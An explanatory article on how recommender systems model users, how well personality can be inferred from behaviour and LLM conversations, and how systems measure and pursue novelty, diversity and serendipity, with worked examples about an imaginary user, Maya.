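# AI recommenders that model personality: how they suggest new experiences, and when personalisation becomes manipulation

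## What does it mean for a recommender to model a person?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person from a set too large to look through. The items may be videos, songs, products, news stories, places to visit or people to follow. Almost every large recommender personalises, meaning it changes what it shows according to a user model. A user model is whatever the system stores or computes about a person to predict what they will do or like.

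A recommender's model of a person is often simpler than the word "model" suggests. It may be a row of star ratings, a list of the last few hundred videos the person watched, a string of numbers that no human can read, a sentence such as "likes trail running", or a score on a personality test. These differ enormously in how much they imply about the person, and how worried anyone should be about a recommender depends partly on which of them it has.

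### One recommendation from start to finish

Maya is an imaginary user of a short-video app. She opens it most evenings, and over the past year she has watched a lot of videos about trail running, some about bread baking and, since her bicycle broke in March, many about bicycle repair. The app chooses what to recommend next through roughly the same steps that real platforms say they use.

A recommender's model of a person starts with records about them. TikTok's listed inputs include the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, and details such as their region, language setting and phone operating system. Social media feeds may also draw on age, job, location and marital status, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026).

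The system computes a user model from these records. The documentation for X's For You feed (X, 2026) describes feeding each user's history of likes, replies and shares into a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models (LLMs, models that read and write text). The company also removed every hand-written feature, so its engineers don't write rules such as "runners might like swimming". To search for suitable posts, the software turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, which is higher when the post is a better match for the user.

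That quick comparison gathers candidates. Examining every video closely for every user would take too much computation, so a fast search first cuts a catalogue of millions or billions of items to a shortlist. The shortlist is still long. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent systems, at Taobao, Pinterest and other companies, that pass between 100 and 1,500 items to the next stage.

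A slower and more careful model then predicts what Maya would do with each candidate. TikTok's predictions include the chance that a user will like, share, finish or skip a video, or watch it for a certain amount of time. X predicts fifteen actions, among them muting the author and reporting the post, and combines them into one score:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

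The company gives positive weights to actions such as liking and sharing, and negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1, a share 3 and a mute −10. For a review of running shoes, the model predicts a 20% chance that Maya will like it, 2% that she will share it and 0.1% that she will mute its author, so the score is 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.25. For an angry clip about cyclists, the chances are 10%, 8% and 0.4%, so the score is 0.10 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.30. The clip ranks first, although Maya is half as likely to like it and four times as likely to mute its author. If the company lowered the weight on sharing enough, the review would rank first, even with the same predictions about Maya.

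After ranking, platforms adjust the results a final time, a step *E2E-GRec* (2025) calls re-ranking, to serve other aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue. TikTok replaces some top-ranked videos if they are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly.

Maya then watches the angry clip to the end, looks at the shoes for eight seconds and puts the phone down. The app stores all of this and uses it to make tomorrow's predictions.

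Some companies are trying to combine these stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a model called OneRec that generates recommendations directly. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a week-long test on the company's main app. OneRec alone raised time spent in the app by 0.01% over the existing multi-stage system, well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as statistically significant. The gain was 0.54% when a separate model chose among OneRec's outputs, so gathering candidates and then choosing among them still worked better than doing both at once.

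### People who liked what you liked

The oldest idea in the field, collaborative filtering, needs no description of the items at all. It rests on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Four users have rated some kinds of video from 1 to 5, and Maya has never watched one about open-water swimming:

| | Trail running | Bread baking | Bicycle repair | Stand-up comedy | Open-water swimming |
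|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Tomas | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leila | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Grant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Across the four columns that everyone has rated, Maya's ratings differ from Tomas's by 2 points in total, from Leila's by 2 and from Grant's by 14. Tomas and Leila are therefore her "neighbours". Their ratings for swimming average 4.5, so the recommender predicts 4.5 for Maya.

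This arithmetic uses no information about water, fitness or Maya's character, and it would work as well if the columns had no names. Real systems use more sophisticated measures and rarely have star ratings, but the same principle applies to clicks and viewing time. In TikTok's example, two users engaged with the same two videos. If one of them also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will too. The main alternative, content filtering, compares a new item with items the person already chose, without using the neighbours' data. Many systems combine the two methods.

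### Behaviour, interests, traits and states

A user model can include a person's behaviour, interests, personality traits and states. Behaviour is what the logs record, such as Maya starting eleven bicycle-repair videos in April and finishing nine. An interest is a topic she tends to seek out or enjoy, such as bicycles. A personality trait is a lasting disposition that shows in many situations, such as being thorough at work, when cooking and when repairing a bicycle. A state is a temporary condition, such as being tired, bored or in a hurry to finish a repair.

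Anything a recommender infers beyond its logs is a guess. The April videos may reflect an interest or only a broken chain, in which case she would like the app to stop suggesting them by June. Google's researchers encountered this problem when they had an LLM write "interest personas", short descriptions of what a person likes, from watch histories on a video platform with billions of users. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users about the results. Over 80% said that the label was a very or extremely close summary of the videos they had watched, while 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. So some people recognised the description of their behaviour but did not especially want more videos on that topic. Common complaints included interests inferred from sporadic viewing and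 interests that had gone out of date.

Traits lie further from the logs. Psychologists usually describe personality by the Big Five, five traits on which everybody scores somewhere between low and high. Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems*, reproduce a ten-item questionnaire that offers a plain sign of each:

- openness: having an active imagination
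- conscientiousness: doing a thorough job
- extraversion: being outgoing and sociable
- agreeableness: generally trusting others
- neuroticism: getting nervous easily

A Big Five personality questionnaire has no items about specific interests such as bicycles or bread, so two people with identical scores might have no favourite video in common. Two devoted cyclists might also differ on all five traits.

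As far as is publicly known, large platforms model behaviour and interests. Since December 2025, Instagram has let users see and edit the topics behind their recommendations, at first for its short videos. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-written summary, and Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives a sample that lists creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation and skateboarding. Google's personas also consist of topics, some of them as narrow as the individual Bengali television series in one viewer's list. X's documentation describes engagement histories and follows, and includes no personality score.

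This evidence is limited because companies keep much of their code secret, and the numbers a system computes from a year of someone's viewing may well reflect their temperament even if none is labelled as a personality trait. A system could therefore treat anxious people differently without any engineer having designed it to. That is different from storing an explicit score for neuroticism, which is done mostly in research systems. The systems that Dhelim and colleagues survey get trait scores from questionnaires or estimate them from posts, photos and browsing. They then look for users with similar personalities, instead of or in addition to users with similar ratings.

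LLMs are blurring the line between modelling a person's interests and modelling their character. They can write a description of a user in ordinary words, called a persona, which can include anything that words can express. Google's version covers only topics. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) uses a prompt that defines a persona as more than a classification of interests, and asks for life rhythms and "personal tendencies or values", such as being practical or emotional. Because both outputs are called personas, the term alone doesn't show whether a system describes hobbies or character.

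States are the least visible of the four. Wang and colleagues concede that their personas, which the system refreshes in the background for a user's later visits, may miss sudden interests. They also say the platform's existing recommender has a severe bias towards recent behaviour. A system with that bias can mistake a state for a taste. If someone with a fever spends an afternoon watching cartoons, for example, it may fill their feed with cartoons.

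### Why new experiences are the hard case

The app can easily recommend another running video to Maya because it has a year of her reactions to running videos, but it has no record of how she reacts to open-water swimming. Its prediction of 4.5 came entirely from Tomas and Leila's ratings, and it may be wrong for reasons that ratings don't record, such as a fear of deep water.

Asking her does not solve the problem either. She knows whether she likes something familiar, and the system has to find out. But if she has never swum in a lake, she can only guess whether she would enjoy it, and there may be no answer until she tries.

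A related difficulty is the cold-start problem, in which the system has no record of a new user. Many services start by having people choose whom to befriend or follow, a practice that Kaplan, Patel and colleagues contrast with TikTok's in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*. Researchers took up personality partly because a ten-item questionnaire gives the system something to match on before the user's first rating. Maya's case is different because the app has plenty of data about her, but all of it is about other things.

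Ordinary training can make matters worse, because the logs record what a person chose next but not what else she would have been glad to see. Chen and colleagues studied a popular training method that rewards a model for generating the recorded choice and penalises the other candidates it generates. On a set of Amazon reviews of office products, the method improved the first few results, but the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the model's top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The model ranked plausible suggestions lower because training had, in effect, taught it to treat them as mistakes.

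The usual answer is exploration, which means showing a person items outside her known interests to discover whether they appeal. Some of these items will bore her, and a ranking model that relies on past reactions will tend to rank unfamiliar items low. In a live test lasting over 30 days, Wang and colleagues had their LLM propose both novel and familiar topics. Videos from the novel topics reached users' screens 41% less often than videos from the familiar ones, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. This comparison may somewhat overstate the appeal of novel topics, because the ranking stage may have let only the most promising new videos through. Still, it suggests that the existing system was underrating things people were willing to try.

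### What counts as success

"Willing to try" here means that people watched. Developers judge most recommenders by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Kuaishou's main reported result was time in the app. Google's researchers report a 0.04% rise in watch time and a 0.03% rise in active users as gains in "viewer value". Engagement is easy to record within seconds, whereas nobody records whether Maya was glad the next morning. Engagement is also profitable. The eNCA article notes that feeds predict what a person will engage with, whether the person likes it or is angered by it, and quotes the Monash University researcher Steven Roberts as saying that "outrage drives engagement and engagement drives profit".

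The system trains on users' past engagement, so it learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations produced. This is called a feedback loop. If the app stops showing Maya bread videos, she stops watching them, and in the logs it then looks as if she has lost interest.

The effect of this feedback loop is less certain than the usual talk of bubbles implies. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each individual's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset, as long as the simulated people kept accepting recommendations at a fixed rate. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which simulates an online shop, found instead that each customer bought a wider range of products, while purchases across all customers became concentrated on fewer products. Both results depend on the programmers'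 assumptions about how people choose, and outside researchers can seldom run the experiment on a real platform for long enough to check.

A recommender with a good model of Maya could show her a lake-swimming video on a Sunday morning, and she might take up something she loves and would never have looked for. It could also use that model to pick the clip that keeps her awake past midnight, or to let an advertiser reach her on the evening when she is least likely to think carefully. The software does the same calculations in both cases. The question is how to tell whether a system is broadening someone's life or steering her for somebody else's benefit, and what would keep it to the former.

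## How well can personality be inferred from what people do and write?

If the makers of Maya's video app wanted to add a personality score to her user model without giving her a questionnaire, they would have to estimate it from her records. Researchers test such estimates by making them for people who have also taken a personality test, then reporting the correlation, r, between the estimated and self-reported scores. An r of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the self-reported scores, an r of 0 means the two have no linear relation, and a negative r means people with higher self-reported scores tend to get lower estimates.

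### Facebook Likes and the Big Five

The best-known early evidence comes from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let people take psychological tests and donate their profile data to research. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the records of 58,466 American volunteers, who had an average of 170 Likes each. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, compressed each row to 100 numbers, and fitted a formula that predicted trait scores from those numbers. They tested the formula on people left out of the fitting. Like collaborative filtering, the method needs only a record of who liked what.

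The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no higher than 0.30 for the other three traits. The same Likes predicted age far better, with a correlation of 0.75. Some Likes had no obvious connection to what they predicted, such as a Like for curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

Kosinski and colleagues report that when people took the openness questionnaire twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50. They conclude that someone's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the person's test score. That conclusion depends a good deal on the weakness of the test, which had 20 questions for all five traits. For the other traits, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was about half the correlation between repeat tests.

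*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from their Facebook Likes correlated with their answers at 0.56, and ratings by their Facebook friends at 0.49. "More accurate" here means closer to how people describe themselves. If a friend notices a stubbornness that the person would never admit to, the friend's rating counts as an error.

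The result also depended on who the human judge was and how many Likes the computer had. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed ten Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

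Other studies have seldom found correlations as high as 0.56. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled earlier research and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Accuracy improved when researchers added demographic details and combined several kinds of data. A larger review, *Digital data and personality* (2024), reports a correlation of 0.30 for computer predictions across 42 studies. For human judges, it reports correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, based on 30 samples totalling 24,124 people. The human and computer studies involved different people and methods, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the general claim that computers judge personality better than people who know us.

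### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Imagine dividing people at the midpoint of a trait, so that half count as high and half as low. If true scores and estimates together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that an estimate puts someone in the correct half is

chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a geometrical explanation. The true score and the estimate can be drawn as two arrows from the same centre, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. Each person is a point, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and their score on each measure is how far they lie along that arrow. A person falls in different halves on the two measures only if their point is in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the arrows. At r = 0 the arrows are at right angles and the wedges cover half the diagram, so the estimate is no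 better than chance. At r = 0.3 the angle is about 72.5 degrees, so the wedges cover 145 of the 360 degrees, or 40%, and the estimate is right 60% of the time.

| Correlation | Chance of the correct half | Spread of true scores among people with the same estimate, as a share of the spread in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 99.5% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.44 | 64.5% | 90% |
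| 0.56 | 69% | 83% |

The right-hand column shows that, at r = 0.3, people who get the same estimate differ from one another almost as much as people picked at random.

A business with millions of users can still do something with this. Say a travel company wants to advertise group tours to extraverts, and its estimates correlate with extraversion at 0.3. If it writes to a million people from the estimated upper half, about 597,000 of them really belong there, instead of the 500,000 it would get by choosing at random. If it writes only to the tenth of its users with the highest estimates, their average extraversion is half a standard deviation above the mean, higher than about 70% of the population. About 29% of them are nevertheless less extraverted than average. The company doesn't need to know which ones, because an unwanted email costs it next to nothing. (Whether extraverts respond better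 to an advertisement written for extraverts is a separate question.)

The same estimate is a poor basis for any decision about Maya herself, because it would put her in the wrong half four times in ten.

### Asking a language model

Researchers needed thousands of completed questionnaires to build the Facebook formulas. An LLM can attempt the task without any, so anyone with access to a chatbot can try it. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of 1,000 myPersonality users in batches of 20, asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the results. The average correlation was 0.29 across both models and 0.31 for GPT-4 alone, ranging for GPT-4 from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. An earlier model trained specifically to predict personality from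 Facebook posts did only a little better, averaging 0.37. The chatbots achieved much of their accuracy with just the first 20 posts.

Correlations don't show whether a model consistently rates people too high or too low, because shifting everyone's score by the same amount does not change r. Both models tended to rate people as more neurotic, less conscientious and less agreeable than the people rated themselves. If an app treats users differently above a fixed neuroticism score, such a shift can change which users pass that threshold.

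In conversation, an LLM can also ask questions, which can make its estimates of personality much more accurate. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. When the researchers set it up to assess personality, its estimates correlated at about 0.44 with scores on a standard questionnaire. Its estimates were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant, which is the more relevant condition for most products because people usually come to a chatbot for help with a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet or finding a recipe.

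In one study, LLMs inferred personality poorly even when people talked about personal things. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three LLMs transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, 518 of them with usable questionnaire scores. In the main test, the highest correlation with the questionnaire for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. The highest for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". In a separate check, one model gave nearly the same trait scores each time it read a transcript, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy. The models also rated too many people highly on agreeableness and conscientiousness. About 100 people scored high on agreeableness or on conscientiousness, and the models put up to 300 more in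 that group. The questionnaire may partly explain the low correlations, because it has only two questions per trait and such a rough measure lowers every correlation with it.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested five models on student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments, and found no combination of model and instructions that worked reliably. They also describe a Czech study of 155 people in which partners and outside raters both judged personality better than GPT-4, which rarely gave anyone a low score.

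The highest recent figures come from the smallest study. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people each had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a second LLM scored the transcripts. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With 33 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion. The chats were also much like a questionnaire. In one, people were asked whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after a long and exhausting day, which is close to a question on an extraversion test.

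Participants rated both their chat-based profiles and their questionnaire results at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion.

Every model in these studies is now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-4 did much better in some conversational roles than in others, while moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference on any trait. What people reveal may therefore limit accuracy as much as the model does.

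### From a shopping record to a persona

Recommenders mostly have data on clicks, and few essays or interviews. The most elaborate recent attempt to infer personality from clicks is *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which a team at the bank JPMorganChase presented at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what other people believe and want. The team uses an LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, to infer the beliefs that would explain what shoppers did. Their data are Amazon shopping sessions from 46 people, with about 275 recorded actions each.

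The pipeline first turns each recorded action into a plain sentence, such as "User selected the 'Cedar Wood (Square Ceramic)' color option." The LLM then reads the web page as it was at that moment and lists what else the shopper could have chosen, because little can be inferred from a choice without knowing the alternatives. It sorts these into main options, secondary options and page elements unrelated to the decision.

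Next, the LLM proposes several beliefs that might explain each choice. When one shopper picked an air freshener called "Cashmere Vanilla" from eight versions, the LLM inferred a taste for subtle luxury and harmonious design. It does the same for whole sessions. From 33 actions in which a shopper found a bicycle tail light, compared handlebar tape and read reviews, it inferred that the shopper was a dedicated cyclist who cares about safety and researches purchases methodically.

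By this point there are between 337 and 3,167 candidate beliefs per person, many of them near-copies. Software removes the duplicates and keeps up to 50, favouring unusual statements that differ from those it has already picked. This stops the persona from filling up with remarks about comparing prices, but it could also give undue weight to a single odd purchase, such as a gift.

In the last stage the LLM writes seven different personas, each describing a kind of person who could have done all this. Its instructions tell it to consider whether someone at the opposite end of a trait might have behaved in the same way. Each persona produces its own trait scores, and the system combines them with the published average for the population:

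final score = (sum of weight × score for each persona + prior strength × population average) / (sum of weights + prior strength)

Good evidence about a trait increases the weights, and poor evidence increases the prior strength. Suppose, for illustration, that the personas' weighted average for someone's conscientiousness is 4.2 and the population average is 3.4. If the evidence is good, the weights might add up to 3 and the prior strength might be 1, which gives an estimate of (3 × 4.2 + 1 × 3.4) / 4 = 4.0. If the evidence is poor, the weights might add up to 1 and the prior strength might be 3, which gives (1 × 4.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 4 = 3.6, close to the population average.

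Chen and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of scoring the same personas. When the LLM read a single persona and estimated the traits directly, the average correlation with people's own scores was −0.008. When the LLM played the persona and answered a personality questionnaire in character, the correlation was −0.103. Combining seven hypotheses gave a correlation of +0.103.

The paper presents this as a change from systematically wrong to roughly right, but a sample of 46 people is too small to show that. A correlation of −0.008 is effectively no relation. The 95% interval around the combined method's result runs from −0.05 to +0.26, so it may be no relation either. In a group this size, the correlation for a single trait has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and extraversion, the trait with the clearest positive result, reached 0.28. The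 correlation for emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, was negative. Even if the combined method's correlation of 0.103 is accurate, it puts people in the correct half of a trait 53% of the time.

On a five-point scale, the combined method's estimates were off by 0.76 points on average, compared with 0.95 for both simpler methods and 0.84 for giving everyone the published population averages. Giving everyone the average scores of these 46 people would have reduced the error to 0.66, though that requires knowing those averages. An estimate can be close to the truth for most people and still be almost useless for telling them apart. The simpler methods also didn't adjust their estimates towards the population average, so it's unclear how much of the combined method's gain over them came from considering several hypotheses.

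Building one persona took about 622 calls to the LLM and cost about $79 at April 2026 prices. At that rate, personas for a million users would cost $79 million, although nearly all of the text processed went into reconstructing web pages, and the team had not tried to reduce costs.

### When the profile is wrong

Someone who reads forty reviews before buying brake pads might be anxious, thorough, short of money or new to bicycle repair. Chen and colleagues use the term "persona bias" for an LLM's tendency to resolve this ambiguity with a stereotype, for instance by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

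Errors of this kind affect some groups more than others. In the Facebook study by Peters and Matz, GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although their self-ratings on those traits did not differ significantly. Women rated themselves higher on neuroticism, but GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. Its errors were larger for men than for women on three of the five traits. It ranked people about equally well within each sex, so a developer who knew about the problem could correct for much of it, but a user reading her own profile could not.

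A longer description of a person is not necessarily more distinctive. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs invented personas and measured the distance between the models' internal representations of them. As the researchers added education, decision style and other details to age and gender, the representations became more alike. In one model, the average distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90. The same may not hold for personas drawn from real records, but the result is a reason to be wary of a profile that sounds specific.

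The harm from a wrong profile depends on what the profile controls. If Maya's app wrongly classifies her as anxious and shows her videos about bicycle safety, she loses a few minutes. The JPMorganChase team also built a prototype banking app whose layout depends on a persona inferred from shopping. Users labelled budget-conscious see spending breakdowns and savings trackers, while those labelled investment-oriented see portfolio summaries and market alerts. A person wrongly labelled budget-conscious might seldom see investments. Users can add, move or dismiss panels, and the app treats these changes as new evidence about them. But a person who uses the savings tracker because it is in front of her will seem to confirm the guess, so the feedback loop can also reinforce a wrong description of her character.

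A prediction can do harm when other people see it. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their purchases and sent them offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could endanger an unmarried woman whose family would punish her for being pregnant, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### Do traits add anything to a detailed record?

A trait score computed from Maya's viewing history adds no new information about her, but it can add knowledge about other people. If people who watch what she watches tend to be high in openness, and people high in openness tend to like foreign films, the score links what Maya watches to foreign films. With enough data, a system can learn that link directly, without anyone naming openness. Her answers to a questionnaire, however, would add new information about her.

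A persona built from someone's interviews, demographic details and personality tests may not help an LLM predict what they do next. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 predict the exact next action of 15 shoppers, it was right 17.1% of the time with such a persona and 19.1% with none. With a persona inferred from the shoppers' behaviour, it was right 25.7% of the time. The team cautions that the inferred personas may owe some of this lead to their format, since they describe particular shopping episodes and the task was to continue one. In another test, the LLM predicted which kinds of product 27 people would shop for in sessions that had not been used to build the personas. Its overall accuracy was the same with the inferred persona as when it reasoned step by step from the raw records, though it ranked the categories somewhat better with the persona.

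Marketing data show a similar pattern. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used personas to predict how customers would behave. Predictions from personas that gave only age and gender were correct 61.8% of the time, compared with between 51% and 53% for detailed customer profiles, which included psychological attributes.

Youyou and colleagues found that a computer's personality judgments, based on Facebook Likes, predicted some outcomes better than people's own trait scores did. The outcomes tested included drug use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer may have measured personality more accurately, but it seems more likely that the Likes also carried information about age, tastes and social circles, which a personality test leaves out. In that case, the extra accuracy came from this behavioural detail and not from a better measure of the traits.

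Chen and colleagues suggest treating personality as a "soft prior", a starting assumption that carries less weight as evidence about the person accumulates. On this view, traits matter most when the system has little relevant data, either because the user is new or because an existing user is considering something unfamiliar. For example, a year of running videos is a poor guide to whether Maya would enjoy a pottery class. Knowing how open she is to new things might improve the guess a little, but the app would need a better way to find that out than inferring it from the same videos.

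## How does a system pick something a person has never tried?

Maya's app could suggest a pottery class, a swim in a lake, or a trail-running film that almost nobody has watched. Each would be new to her in a different way, so a developer who wants the app to suggest more new things has to decide which kind of newness to measure.

### Novelty, diversity and serendipity

Novelty is how much an item differs from what people have seen before, and diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another. Vargas and Castells (2011), in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, set out the usual formulas. One of them counts an item as novel if few people have come across it:

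popularity novelty = −log₂(share of users who have encountered the item)

A video that half of all users have seen scores 1, and a video that one user in 1,024 has seen scores 10. Another formula compares the item with the person's own history:

distance novelty = average dissimilarity between the item and the items in the person's history

An item can score high on one measure and low on the other. A dance clip that half of all users have watched has low popularity novelty, but its distance novelty is high for Maya, who never watches dancing. The obscure trail-running film has high popularity novelty but low distance novelty for her.

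The standard measure of diversity is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of items in a list. If two running videos differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each differs from a pottery video by 0.9, the diversity of the three is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.67. Diversity doesn't require novelty. A list of running, baking and bicycle-repair videos is diverse even though Maya has seen plenty of each.

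Vargas and Castells also weight an item's novelty by the chance that the person will notice it and like it, since an unfamiliar video is of little use at the bottom of the list. But these formulas score items, and the scores may not match how people perceive a list. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) warn that researchers oversimplify when they use computed scores in place of human judgments, and call for more work to validate the scores.

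Serendipity, roughly a happy discovery the person wasn't looking for, is harder to define. Researchers most often describe it as a mix of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. For *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), Binst, Michiels and Smets interviewed 17 people in Belgium about valuable discoveries they had made on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that a serendipitous encounter has to feel fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and their framework gives each quality an opposite, such as "brainrot" for enriching.

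Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, turned this framework into a questionnaire, which they refined through 27 further interviews. In one of their examples, a person reading the news on Reddit comes across a video about which wild plants and mushrooms are toxic, then explores several foraging communities. User studies often ask only whether recommendations were new, which would not distinguish this experience from watching a forgettable video on an unfamiliar subject. Other researchers wrote their own questions about surprise or about being glad to have found the item. They measured different experiences, but all concluded that their systems had produced serendipity.

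*RecField* (2026) compared two versions of a tool for organising films, one with recommendations and one without. When rating their favourite films, people who had the recommendations said they wanted to watch them more and that the films broadened their tastes more, but they did not find them significantly more unexpected.

Asking people is slow, so developers also estimate serendipity from old records. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) places every item on a chart of overall popularity against similarity to the user's history. The safe choices lie along one edge of the chart, where no other item is both more popular and more similar. An item scores only if it is among the user's real choices, which the researchers hid from the recommender, and it scores higher the further it lies from that edge. One user in the data mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers, but had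 also watched *Retroactive*, a little-known 1997 science-fiction film. A recommender would get a high score for suggesting it.

This method stops a system from scoring well by recommending random obscure items. It also doesn't count a film that the user would have loved but never came across, which is the case that matters most for discovery.

### A bonus for uncertainty

A recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted value may never find out that it has underrated something else. A crude remedy is to pick an item at random now and then. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) contrasts this with "upper confidence bound" methods, which direct exploration towards the items the system knows least about. They choose the item with the highest value of

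score = predicted value + α × uncertainty

where α is a number that the developer sets. A larger α means more exploration.

Imagine that Maya's app suggests activities for Saturday, and that she can accept or decline. The app predicts her answer from suggestions it has already made to her and to people with similar histories. The predicted value is the share they accepted. For the uncertainty it uses 0.5/√n, where n is the number of suggestions so far. This is the largest possible standard error of such a share, meaning roughly how far it could be off by chance. With invented numbers and α = 2, the scores are:

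| Activity | Suggested | Accepted | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening trail run | 625 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Bread-baking workshop | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Lake swim | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Without the bonus, the trail run ranks first by a wide margin. Adding the bonus makes the app suggest the swim, even though it has the lowest predicted value of the three. The swim ranks first only if α is above about 1.3.

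The bonus shrinks as people accept or decline suggestions. Suppose the app suggests the swim 12 more times and people accept 6 times. The predicted value is still 0.50, but the uncertainty has fallen to 0.125, so the score is 0.75 and the trail run ranks first again. If people accept 10 of the 12, the predicted value rises to 0.75, the score stays at 1.00, and the app keeps suggesting the swim.

Mathematicians judge such rules by their regret, which is the total value lost compared with always making the best choice. In the simplest setting, with a fixed set of options and no information about individual users, a well-chosen bonus keeps regret within a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of suggestions made. The limit only about doubles between a thousand suggestions and a million.

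*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) adapted the idea to individual readers. Its method, LinUCB, describes each case by a list of features and predicts the payoff as a weighted sum of them, which lets it calculate the uncertainty directly. An article gets a small bonus if the system has already shown it to many similar readers, and a large one if the reader is unlike anyone who has seen it.

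The formula uses the system's uncertainty, which can differ from the user's. If Maya has swum in lakes since childhood but never watched a video about it, the app will treat swimming as unexplored. The payoff is also whatever the developer chose to record, so a system that counts clicks will explore to get more clicks.

### What happens on live platforms

Exploration is harder in a live service because the rest of the system reacts to it. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting more new music onto the YouTube Music homepage. It used two-week A/B tests (live experiments that randomly give users different versions) with millions of daily visitors in each group. The lightest change raised the scores of recent releases just before the app displayed them. The ranking model retrains continuously on what listeners do, and this cancelled out changes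 that adjusted only the final scores.

Another change corrected for the advantage items get from appearing at the top of the page. It made popular items less dominant and recommendations more diverse, but did not lead people to new music. New releases gained most from methods that used the model's uncertainty. One multiplied an item's score by a bonus that grew with that uncertainty. These methods measurably reduced either engagement or diversity.

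Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found that simply showing more unfamiliar items on the shopping platform Taobao produced no significant gain in discovery and risked reducing engagement. The ranking models had little information about these items and systematically scored them too high. Reusing candidates that had scored highly but had never been shown to anyone worked better. It raised the number of product categories users discovered by 3.47% and the number of videos they watched to the end by 2.62%, but did not significantly change total video views.

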